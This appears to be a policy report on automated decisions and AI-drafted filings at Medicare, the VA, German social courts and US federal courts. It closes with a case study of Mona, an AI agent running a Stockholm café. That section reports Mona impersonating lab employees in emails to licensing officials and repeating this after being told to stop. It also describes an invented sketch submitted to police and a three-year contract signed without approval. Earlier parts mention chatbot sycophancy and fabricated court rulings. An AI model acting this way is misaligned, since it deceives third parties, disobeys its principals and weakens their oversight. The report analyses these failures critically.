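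CMS has a reasonable case for looking at these services more closely. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that spending per person on skin substitutes ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, a gap that differences in patients' health probably cannot explain. Earlier prior authorisation programmes in traditional Medicare also cut spending on the services they covered, but lower spending alone does not show that the treatments patients did not receive were unnecessary.

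Much of the criticism concerns how CMS pays the reviewers. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes the agency's request for applications, which promises each company a percentage of the reduction in spending that CMS can attribute directly to that company's reviews. If the share were 10%, an invented figure, refusing a $5,000 implant would earn the company $500 whether or not the patient needed it, and approving it would earn the company nothing. The required clinician is a weaker safeguard if the same company pays her.

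CMS tries to offset this incentive. According to HSG's *WiSeR, Faster, Fairer?*, a company's pay also depends on the speed and accuracy of its decisions, how well it communicates with providers and how often its denials are overturned. Counting overturned denials is sensible, but the count omits the 990 that nobody contests. A company could score well by wrongly denying the patients least likely to contest the decision. This could happen without anyone intending it if the company's software learned from past cases which denials stood. CMS can guard against this only by checking a sample of uncontested denials.

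CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, shortly before the launch, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS says it is committed to timely, accurate and transparent reviews and will take corrective action where necessary. A House committee voted in September 2025 to block money for the model, but Congress left the ban out of the spending act that became law in February 2026, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. WISeR is still in its first year, so it is probably too early to know how many of its refusals were wrong.

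### Veterans' claims

Unlike the insurers, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has published an audit of a random sample of automated decisions, including cases nobody complained about. The decisions concern a monthly benefit for the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. The VA's software reads the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules and, if the claim passes all of them, grants the benefit and writes the letter. Some claims go from start to finish without human involvement. The software cannot refuse anyone, because any claim it cannot grant goes to an employee.

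*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the VA's Office of Inspector General, examined 160 of roughly 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. From this sample, the office estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or their accompanying letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. The evidence still supported most of the grants. At least 190 of them, about 2%, led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. The local broadcaster WFDD therefore overstated the harm in its headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). In one case, according to Task & Purpose, the system wrongly approved $22,692 in two days for the family of a man who had died of heart disease.

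Most of the other faults were in the explanations. Federal law requires the VA to summarise the evidence it considered and to list the findings in the claimant's favour. The software typically listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 of the notices left out the favourable findings. This omission can matter even to a widow who is receiving her money. A finding that she was the veteran's lawful spouse, for example, binds the VA in later decisions unless someone shows a clear error, but she cannot easily rely on it if no one has told her about it.

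The VA could have fixed part of this before it began. An analyst reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and staff closed the report the same month without changing anything. The department started phasing in the system in May. Later quality checks missed the problem because reviewers used a shorter checklist for automated claims, which covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and reached the right result, but not whether the letter met the legal requirements.

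The VA agreed with only part of the first recommendation, which was to strengthen and monitor the automation. It also objected to the inspector general's treatment of claims involving high blood pressure. The inspector general's office replied that it had deliberately sampled more of these claims and had not concluded that they were more prone to error. The VA also said it was moving to a new automation platform.

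At a House hearing after the April audit, Robert Orifici, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that a trained employee decides every claim in the far larger disability compensation programme. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that about 600,000 claims were pending, 80% of them at the evidence-gathering stage, where AI could help without deciding anything. Orifici's statement does not contradict the audit, because survivors' claims are not disability claims, but Congress might reasonably have expected the same assurance for both. The PACT Act of 2022 required the VA to plan its modernisation on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", and the VA did not disclose in the plan it submitted that some survivors' claims were already handled that way.

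Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, objected that the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She argued that a smaller staff cannot review claims as well, particularly when the new tools often give examiners wrong information that they must correct. She opposes the cuts and offered no error rates, but two other inspector general reviews suggest that she is right to worry about the quality of human review.

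An earlier VA system collected blood pressure readings into a summary for the employee who decided the claim. According to Fox News' *Veterans plagued by errors in health benefit system due to computer mishap*, the inspector general checked 60 of these claims and found that more than a quarter had been decided wrongly. The employees had worked from incomplete summaries. The article also shows that they reviewed claims only at the very end of the process, which is where the US tax agency plans to put its employees too. Automation bias could explain the errors, but an equally possible explanation is that nobody can notice a reading that is missing from the page.

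Employees who overrule the software are not always right either. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) looked at about 26,600 overrides that concerned repeat examinations or rating the same symptoms twice. About 9,900, or 37%, were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. The cost so far was small, roughly $67,200, but the errors show that a count of overrides does not prove careful review.

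### When patients use AI too

Patients can now use software to appeal denials, too. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health take the denial letter and some facts about the patient's condition. A language model then identifies the insurer's stated reason and drafts an appeal that responds to it, ideally citing the plan's own criteria and medical research. The patient or their doctor checks the draft and sends it. General chatbots can do much the same. In either case, the model may invent a study or a symptom, and an ill person working alone may not notice.

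Easier appeals could make decisions more accurate. If 500 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example appealed instead of ten, far fewer wrongful denials would stand, and the reversal rate would be a much better measure of the insurer's real error rate. The insurer could also no longer count on people giving up. A batch process such as PxDx would benefit most, because a diagnosis missing from its criteria would lead to repeated appeals on the same grounds, and the insurer could correct the criteria once for everybody.

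All of this depends on someone reading the appeals properly. At 20 minutes each, ten appeals take a doctor a little over three hours, but 500 take about four weeks of full-time work. An insurer that hires no more doctors will have to shorten the reviews or let software sort the appeals. Software that applies the same criteria to the same codes would mostly repeat the first decision. Polished letters could also make weak cases harder to tell from strong ones. Public agencies face a similar problem when requests surge, although an insurer can reduce the number of appeals by wrongly denying fewer claims.

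Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of appeals written with and without these tools, so it is unclear whether the tools help patients win more often or only increase the number of appeals. They probably help most when a claim was denied over a missing document or a wrong code, because the letter then gives the reviewer new information. They are likely to help least when the insurer already had the full record but no clinician read it, because those patients need a person to review the file, and a better letter may not make that happen.

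## AI-written requests and lawsuits at agencies and courts

A chatbot can turn a photograph of an official letter into an objection or a lawsuit within minutes. When a patient uses one to appeal a denied treatment, the extra work falls on the insurer that denied it. A court has to deal with whatever people send, even though it usually had no part in the decision they are contesting.

### Why cheaper drafting brings more requests

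Consider a tenant whose council has refused her a payment of £400. She thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of overturning the decision. Under the simple model that Schmitz and colleagues use, she files a challenge if:

- p × B > c

Here p is her chance of success, B is the benefit, and c is what filing costs her in money, time and worry. On average, a challenge is worth 0.1 × £400 = £40 to her. If she has to look up the rules and write the letter herself, at a cost equivalent to £60, she doesn't file. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £1, she files, although her case is no stronger. A one-in-ten chance is fairly realistic. At a German court that hears welfare disputes, 12.1% of the claims completed in 2025 succeeded in full, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*.

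Filing is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least c/B, the cost of filing divided by the amount claimed. For a £400 claim, cutting the cost from £60 to £1 lowers this threshold from 15% to 0.25%, which lets in many weak claims. It also lets in strong claims for small sums, because the old cost deterred claims with a low expected value regardless of their merit. Someone with an 80% chance of recovering £50 can expect £40 on average, so she would not have filed at a cost of £60 but would at £1.

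AI can also change how likely people think they are to win, and so whether they sue. Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court for Lower Saxony and Bremen, finds that AI often advises people to go to court, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) suggests that language models may encourage weak lawsuits through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. If a chatbot persuaded the tenant that her chance of winning was 50%, she would expect £200 on average and file even at the old cost of £60. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

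The model leaves out the work a request creates for the office that receives it. An official might need two hours to read a challenge, whether the tenant spent a weekend or a minute on it.

### What a small increase does to waiting times

Imagine an office that can complete 100 cases a day. In a simple queue, the average time a case spends there, from arrival to decision, is:

- mean time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

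The result depends heavily on how close the office is to its limit:

- at 90 arrivals a day: 1 / (100 − 90) = 0.1 day
- at 99 arrivals a day: 1 / (100 − 99) = 1 day
- above 100 arrivals a day: the backlog keeps growing, and the formula no longer applies

If an office can handle 100 requests a day, a 10% rise from 90 to 99 makes people wait ten times as long. At 105 a day, the office falls behind by five requests daily, or 1,250 over 250 working days. Longer requests have a similar effect. If each one takes 10% more time to read, capacity falls to about 91 a day, and a request takes about 1.1 days even if the office still receives only 90 a day.

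The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary randomly around a fixed average, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that one official takes cases in order from a single queue and that nobody withdraws. The times it gives are long-run averages. Real courts have many judges, put urgent cases first and may work faster when files pile up, so the numbers illustrate the danger of running close to capacity but do not predict any court's delays.

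### Eighty-four reported surges

Agentic flooding can involve more requests (quantitative flooding) or more complex ones (qualitative flooding). Schmitz and colleagues had language models search the web for examples in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and justice, in each of 12 countries. The search found 2,288 candidate services.

A case had to meet three criteria to enter the dataset: AI could plausibly have made that particular request easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and the government or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. After one of the researchers reviewed the cases by hand, 84 remained, from 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of them, officials themselves attributed the change to AI.

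Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 cases showing both. In 87% of the cases, people had used a language model to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort, then submitted it themselves. Examples include objections to Dutch property valuations, comments on Japan's energy plan and Brazilian disability claims backed by AI-generated medical certificates. The researchers found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

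The 87% may partly reflect what officials can notice. A long complaint in smooth legal prose stands out, but an agent filling in a tax form leaves the same entries a person would.

The data cannot show that AI caused these surges, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that it did. They looked only for positive cases, they have yearly volumes for just 25 of them, and requests to some services were already rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent, and understaffed offices may find it convenient to blame AI.

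The 84 cases include Australian freedom-of-information requests, which people use to ask an agency for documents it holds. A request that takes a minute to write can take officials days to answer, because they have to find the documents and decide what to release. The federal government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees, and opposition and crossbench politicians attacked its plans as undemocratic. Governments can have other reasons for wanting fewer requests, so its claim is weaker evidence of a surge than a court's filing statistics.

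### Germany's social courts

German social courts decide disputes over matters such as welfare benefits and statutory health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and, if they lose, do not have to pay the other side's lawyers, according to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*. Filing therefore requires little from them except effort, which a chatbot reduces.

The largest increase has been in urgent applications, which ask the court to order a provisional measure, often a payment, while the main case continues. Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* cites a survey by the judges' journal Deutsche Richterzeitung, which found that ordinary claims rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent cases by 47%. The rise was steeper in 2026. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications more than doubled, from 1,495 in the first half of 2025 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, while ordinary claims rose by 21%. Huss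 attributes most of the increase to AI.

Nobody knows exactly how many of these people used AI. The courts rely on signs such as long general remarks about the law with little about the claimant's own situation, which the case often depends on. Hamburg's justice senator, Anna Gallina, told reporters that some applications run to 80 pages when one or two would do. She added that not all of it is nonsense, so judges have to read everything closely.

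Before the surge, new cases at the courts fell by 182,099 nationwide between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), an association that represents people who depend on social benefits. In Hesse, the decline ended in 2025, when new cases rose by almost 20% (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026).

Several courts coped well that year. Sozialgericht Detmold received 11% more cases but completed more than it received, so its backlog shrank slightly. The president of Sozialgericht Duisburg thinks AI was largely responsible for a jump in urgent cases there in the second half of the year. The court's backlog grew by only 4.4%, and the average duration of proceedings fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months, according to its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Both courts evidently found some spare capacity, which the queue model does not allow for.

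Courts are unlikely to keep this up when urgent applications double within a year. They can still decide these applications quickly by leaving other cases for later. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) reports that urgent cases took about 0.8 months on average in 2025, almost unchanged, and that claims took 12.5 months. Huss reports that urgent cases in Lower Saxony are now lengthening the main proceedings. The people waiting longest may therefore be other benefit claimants, including many who never used AI.

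Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, calls the success rate of AI-written urgent applications "extremely low". The available figures are less dramatic, but they mostly predate the steepest increase and do not separate out AI-written cases. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the ordinary claims that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. This small decline is consistent with somewhat weaker claims coming in, but it could have other causes.

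### Lawsuits without a lawyer in US federal courts

The best data on AI and litigation come from the United States, where federal courts record whether each side has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which someone represented themselves stayed near 11% for nearly two decades, then rose from 11.4% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

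Almost all of the increase comes from plaintiffs. The number of plaintiffs without a lawyer nearly doubled, while the number of defendants without one fell slightly. Civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases account for much of the growth, and patent and securities cases for hardly any. Shah and Levy explain this pattern with a fuller version of the filing model, in which a person can hire a lawyer, sue without one or not sue. AI makes suing without a lawyer easier, which matters most in cases where writing the complaint is the main hurdle. Cases with lawyers did not become rarer, so many of the new plaintiffs probably would not otherwise have sued. But some may have gone without a lawyer they would otherwise have hired, while other represented cases took their place.

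To estimate the burden on courts, Shah and Levy matched the cases with 46 million docket entries, the items in a court's running record of a case, such as motions, orders and hearing dates. They counted entries from the first 180 days of each case in the 54 district courts (out of 94) with complete data. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without a lawyer were producing 158% more entries per court than before AI. Entries per case rose by an average of 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the growth came from an increase in the number of cases. Entries per case with a lawyer also rose, by 23%. The 158% covers only cases without a lawyer, and an entry can be anything from a one-line order to a long motion, so a court's total workload rose by much less.

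Shah and Levy also tested for AI directly by running a random sample of 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

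The sample includes complaints written by lawyers. It also contains too few by people representing themselves, because it comes from a public archive of documents uploaded by users of a browser extension, many of whom are lawyers, journalists and researchers. The 18% is therefore not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI. A critique from Georgetown Law, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented. Its warning that detectors miss paraphrased text and may wrongly flag people who write in a second language is better supported. The program flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms were rare in this material, so it is more likely to have missed AI use than to have exaggerated it.

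Georgetown Law also argues that economic distress could explain the surge, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But this would mainly increase the number of defendants without lawyers, which fell. A better objection is that the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. That may have added to the 2025 increase, but the share of self-represented cases had already risen three percentage points in the fiscal year ending in September 2024. Georgetown Law also reads the same court data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, a period Shah and Levy regard as stable. If that reading is right, large swings can happen without AI.

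Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Chatbots became available to everyone at once, so there are no courts without them to use as a comparison. Still, the timing, the types of case and the growing amount of AI text in complaints all fit that explanation, and no rival explanation fits all three as well.

### How the new cases end

The extra lawsuits have not changed the typical outcome much. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. The cases took about as long as before. Slower cases might have different outcomes, but many of the recent ones are still open.

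Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that seem to be AI-written with the rest. The study covers civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal statutes, and scores each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths are, how varied its vocabulary is and how often it uses words typical of AI. Some complaints scored highly even before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson estimates AI use from the increase alone, which comes to 13.9% of complaints not written on a court form. The high-scoring complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

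A polished complaint can fail because federal courts look for specific facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot has only the facts that the user provides. But the comparison doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use a chatbot, and careful users may edit the text until it no longer scores highly. The result is compatible with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found. Only about 18% of the completed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison had high scores, so their extra dismissals would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one percentage point.

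### Invented rulings

A language model writes text that resembles its training data, and citations to court rulings are easy to imitate. Unless the model looks the ruling up, it may produce a plausible name, date and case number for a decision that does not exist. It may also cite a real decision for something the court never held, which takes longer to discover.

*Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI Dokumente* (Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, 2026) reports over 1,300 known court cases involving AI by April 2026, many with invented or distorted rulings. This count doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out cases that nobody noticed. Neither Cohen-Sasson nor Shah and Levy checked whether the citations in their samples were real.

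Lawyers have also cited rulings invented by AI, and courts have punished them for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing rulings that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. In a 2025 case before the High Court in London, 18 of the 45 rulings cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court warned that lawyers who do this could face contempt proceedings.

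Sanctions work less well against people who represent themselves than against lawyers. American federal rules require both to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing, and a judge can fine people who represent themselves or dismiss their case. German social courts can impose costs on a claimant who continues a case after the judge has explained that it is abusive. But a lawyer has a licence and a reputation to lose, while someone who sues once over a missing benefit payment may have no money for a fine and no idea that a citation in the filing was false. Punishing that person would probably do little to stop others from making the same mistake.

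Software could help more with checking citations. In response to AI-assisted filings, South Korea has introduced a service that verifies case numbers, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Such a check can catch a citation to a nonexistent ruling before a judge spends time looking for it. Someone still has to read the real rulings to see whether they support the argument.

### The case for letting people file

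Before chatbots, many of these people had no realistic way to challenge a decision. Germany has about 1,600 lawyers who specialise in social law, compared with more than 11,300 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, and few of them would probably take a dispute over a few hundred euros. In the United States, a federal lawsuit costs $405 to file, and the plaintiff must work out why a federal court has jurisdiction and write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. A tool that explains a refusal letter and drafts a reply gives ordinary people some of the help that companies and agencies have always paid for.

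The new lawsuits have also produced some settlements. If filings double and the success rate stays the same, twice as many people succeed. Shah and Levy count more than 900 settlements per quarter among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, up from about 390 before AI. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500 per quarter. Keeping these plaintiffs out of court would have prevented the additional settlements as well as the additional dismissals. The quality of the settlements is unknown.

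In 2025, authorities in Saxony conceded 1,403 social court claims without a ruling. If someone never files, she cannot obtain such a concession, and the agency may never learn of its mistake. Cohen-Sasson points out that even losing can have some value for a person who wanted someone independent to consider her complaint.

In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that people without a lawyer still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether they have gained access to justice in any substantive sense. Cohen-Sasson calls what they have gained "access to drafting". AI may be bringing in new people, since about 79% of the plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints were suing for the first time in the study's data, compared with 70% of the others. But the benefits do not seem to go mainly to the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing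 fee was waived because they could not afford it fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards.

Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden on the courts, given that companies can use AI to file debt collection cases in bulk. The objection is fair about blame, but judges still have limited time. When a judge spends an afternoon reading 80 pages of general legal remarks, the next claimant has to wait, so the conflict is often between two people who both need the money.

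The British government would also need more money if AI helped everyone who qualifies for benefits to claim them, because the DWP bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. Schmitz and colleagues think cuts to entitlements are likely if that money is not available. Administrative burden already saves money by keeping some eligible people from claiming, and no minister has had to defend those savings openly. Cutting entitlements instead would make the savings a political decision.

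### Fees, limits, redesign and AI

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories after receiving five times as many as usual, a flood that its editor blamed on AI. Courts and most agencies cannot stop accepting submissions. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of their 84 cases. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and redesigned something in 13. The researchers did not measure whether these responses worked, so the comparison below relies mostly on earlier surges and reasoning.

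| Response | Speed | Likely effect | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where a payment system exists, slower if the law must change | Fewer requests, but not shorter ones | People without spare cash |
| Limits on number or length | Fairly fast | A cap on number stops repeat filers; a page limit saves reading time | People with several genuine disputes or a complicated one |
| Redesign | Months for a form, years for a new system | Makes requests easier to process | People who cannot use the new channel without help |
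| AI processing | Pilots within a year or so | More cases per official, if the output is reliable | People whose facts the software misses |

The presidents of Germany's higher social courts have called for a €15 fee for each urgent application, to make people consider whether their case is really urgent. Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that Saxony's justice minister proposed a €15 fee and that Hesse supported her. The state justice ministers could not agree on it at their conference in November 2026, and a working group is to make proposals by their next meeting in February. Only the federal parliament could introduce the fee.

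Judging by the filing model, a fee of this size would probably be a poor filter. For the tenant with a £400 claim, a £15 fee would raise the total cost of filing from £1 to £16, and the lowest chance of winning at which filing is worthwhile from 0.25% to 4%. With a 10% chance, she would still file. A fee high enough to deter her, at least £39, would also deter the person with an 80% chance of recovering £50. In the US, the surge since ChatGPT's release came even though most self-represented plaintiffs did not have the $405 fee waived, but the sums at stake there are often much larger.

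A small fee stops people who cannot pay it, however strong their claim. The advocacy article *Neue Gebühr für die Klage beim Sozialgericht* describes Jennifer from Leipzig, who has €18 left in her account. The job centre has reduced her benefit because it still counts wages from a job that has ended. A fee of €15 would leave her €3. Jens Blüggel, president of the higher social court of North Rhine-Westphalia, suggests waiving the fee for people who apply in person at the court, but that would not help people too ill to travel. The VdK opposes any fee and wants the federal and state governments to give the courts more staff and better technology, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026).

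Limiting how many cases one person may file would mainly stop serial litigants and organised campaigns. To enforce such a limit, an institution must be able to identify people reliably, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. But if most people with AI-written complaints are suing for the first time, as Cohen-Sasson's data suggest, a limit of two or three cases a year would barely affect them. A page limit would probably help more. Holger Lange, who heads the VdK's legal department, proposes restricting claims to a few pages, as the European Court of Human Rights does. A chatbot can shorten its own draft in seconds, so most claimants could comply with little effort, and judges would have much less to read. Courts would need to make exceptions for people with long medical histories.

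A good form goes further by asking for the facts the judge needs. Lower Saxony's social courts already offer simple forms, and their staff will write down a claim for someone who comes in. Jennifer could state which payment is missing and what will happen if it does not arrive, and attach a bank statement showing that her wages have stopped. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German association of judges, proposes assisted digital access to both urgent and ordinary proceedings, modelled on pilot projects in the civil courts. This looks like the best option for claimants, but larger redesigns can take years and often require new laws. All 13 redesigns that Schmitz and colleagues recorded were small.

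Courts are turning to AI too. Baden-Württemberg is developing an assistant that would structure and summarise long submissions, and plans to test it in selected social courts from next year. German law requires a human to make the final decision. Shah and Levy say that American federal judges may not currently use AI to draft opinions. Their suggestions for increasing the courts' capacity include relaxing that rule and sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts.

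A summary by an AI assistant could spare judges from reading much of the padding that chatbots produce, but it could also omit a crucial fact, as at the IRS. The assistant would save the most time on the longest submissions, where judges are also least likely to check the original.

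## An AI agent applies for permits in Stockholm

Most people who used AI to write requests to agencies and courts still submitted them themselves. But the American startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of opening a café. In the spring of 2026, Mona filed an application on a Swedish police website and wrote to the Stockholm officials who license alcohol sales.

### A café with an AI manager

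Andon Labs mainly tests AI models for their developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. For this experiment, it rented premises in Stockholm, gave the lease to the agent, Mona, and let it spend real money. Mona initially ran on Google's Gemini model. The lab gave Mona basic instructions, Brooks (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*. It told Mona to try to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them.

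Mona could send emails, interview job applicants by phone, order supplies and message staff on Slack, a workplace chat service. It hired two baristas. A screen in the café gave the starting budget as 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), of which 18,486 kronor remained in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the money went on setting up the café, and sales have stayed low. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

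People did other work besides making the coffee. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the baristas' legal employer. One of its employees lives nearby and looks after the cash register and the technology, though she rarely comes in. The baristas receive the deliveries, and one had to do so at 5 a.m. on his day off after Mona placed an emergency order, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, says that its businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That may be true of the café's daily decisions, but Mona could not have opened the café alone.

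### Permits, BankID and an invented sketch

Mona's dealings with the outside world sometimes went wrong because it lacked a fact, and at other times because it deceived someone, disregarded an instruction or did something that nobody had clearly permitted.

The agent began by reading the lease and listing urgent tasks, including registering the food business and getting the landlord's approval. Brooks reports that it got a food-handling permit, apparently without trouble.

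The first serious obstacle was BankID, an electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to their customers. People use it to log in to private and public services and to sign documents. Mona could not use it, so according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian report on the experiment, Mona chose business partners that did not ask for it. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with the energy company Vattenfall without comparing prices, and arranged the café's internet connection by email. For steps that required BankID, such as registering the business and filing taxes, Mona asked people for help.

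The weakness in Mona's electricity purchase was that it could commit the café to three years of payments without anyone's approval. Mona deceived nobody in making the purchase. It could have found a good price and then asked a person to sign.

BankID kept Mona out of some services, as an identity check should, but it also steered the agent towards the offices with the weakest checks. If many agents behave this way, those offices will receive a disproportionate share of agents' requests. When BankID required a person to sign, it protected the institution only if that person first read what Mona had prepared.

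The Swedish police handle applications for outdoor seating, and their online service did not require BankID. For its first application, Mona generated a sketch of the seating area, although it had never seen the street outside the café. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona later obtained the permit. This account comes from the lab's own post about the café, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

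The sketch was wrong first of all because Mona didn't know what the pavement looked like. Mona made similar mistakes inside the café, where it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. But when a business owner sends the police a drawing of a pavement, the police will assume that someone has looked at it. By submitting the sketch as evidence, Mona falsely claimed that someone had, whether or not anything in the model amounted to an intention to deceive. The invented rulings in AI-written lawsuits have the same flaw.

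A person could have prevented this by taking a photograph and measuring the pavement. The police caught the problem, perhaps because they can compare a sketch with the street. An invented letter saying that a neighbour didn't object to the tables might have been harder to spot.

### Emails in other people's names

Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing office with the names of Andon Labs employees. Its stated reason, according to PYMNTS, was that officials would respond faster to a human name. The emails misled the officials whether or not that was the real reason.

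This was both dishonest and unauthorized. The lab had let Mona write to authorities on the café's behalf, but not in the name of a particular employee. Officials could reasonably have held the employees to statements the employees might never have seen. If Mona was right that people get faster replies, an agent that honestly identifies itself will wait longer.

The application may have been premature anyway. Until 1 June 2026, a restaurant needed its own kitchen and had to offer food to get a permanent permit to serve alcohol, according to *Food service requirement abolished*, a page on Verksamt, an official Swedish website for businesses. Brooks mentions permits for food handling and outdoor seating but none for alcohol.

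Andon Labs told Mona to stop using employees' names. Mona promised to stop, but soon sent another message in a different colleague's name. Mona may have disobeyed, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Hanna Petersson, a member of the lab's technical staff, blames Mona's ordering mistakes on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Old orders fall outside the window, and the instruction to stop may have too. Alternatively, Mona may have applied the instruction only to the first colleague's name.

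The remedy depends on the explanation. If Mona lost the instruction, the lab could have kept it permanently in the model's context. If Mona read it too narrowly, clearer wording might have been enough. Neither would restrain an agent that ignores its instructions. It would have been more reliable for the email system to label every message as written by an AI agent, with Mona unable to change or remove the label. Officials would then have known not to trust the signature, whatever the reason for it.

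### People who never agreed to take part

Willison objects that experiments like this "steal time from people" who never chose to take part. His examples are the police officers who had to deal with the sketch and the suppliers who often got several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona tried to cancel or change a mistaken order. He thinks a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others.

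Andon Labs defends the café as a controlled experiment meant to show how agents fail before companies use them without oversight. Hanna Petersson expects AI to become a large part of working life and wants to find out beforehand what ethical questions this raises, for example when an AI hires people (Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*). The lab also says it formally employs all the workers, so nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgement alone.

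The defence has some force. Finding out at a small café that an agent will impersonate its colleagues does fairly little harm, and the lab published what it found. The burden on the authorities also seems to have been small. The police returned one application, as they presumably do with many written by people. But an agent can produce in seconds a bad sketch that would take a café owner an evening, so agents could send the authorities many more of them.

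The defence is weak in that the lab's safeguards covered its own workers, while the officials had no comparable protection and, as Willison says, no choice. The lab also had reason to expect dishonesty. Brooks reports that in an earlier simulation, an agent running a vending machine business promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

Having a reviewer approve each message would have made the trial less realistic, but the lab could still have learned most of what it wanted to know. Mona would still have written the email in an employee's name, and the reviewer could have recorded it and stopped it before it reached the licensing office. The lab would have missed only the officials' response and Mona's reaction to it. The lab should have started checking Mona's emails to the authorities after the first impersonation at the latest.

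Almost everything known about these dealings comes from Andon Labs. Journalists visited the café and described its staff, stock and losses, but they did not publish the police's or the licensing office's side. The lab sells tests of AI models, so striking successes and failures both bring it useful attention. Its admission that Mona impersonated employees is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but its claims of success need more caution. For example, Lukas Petersson says the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, but Brooks reports that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden.

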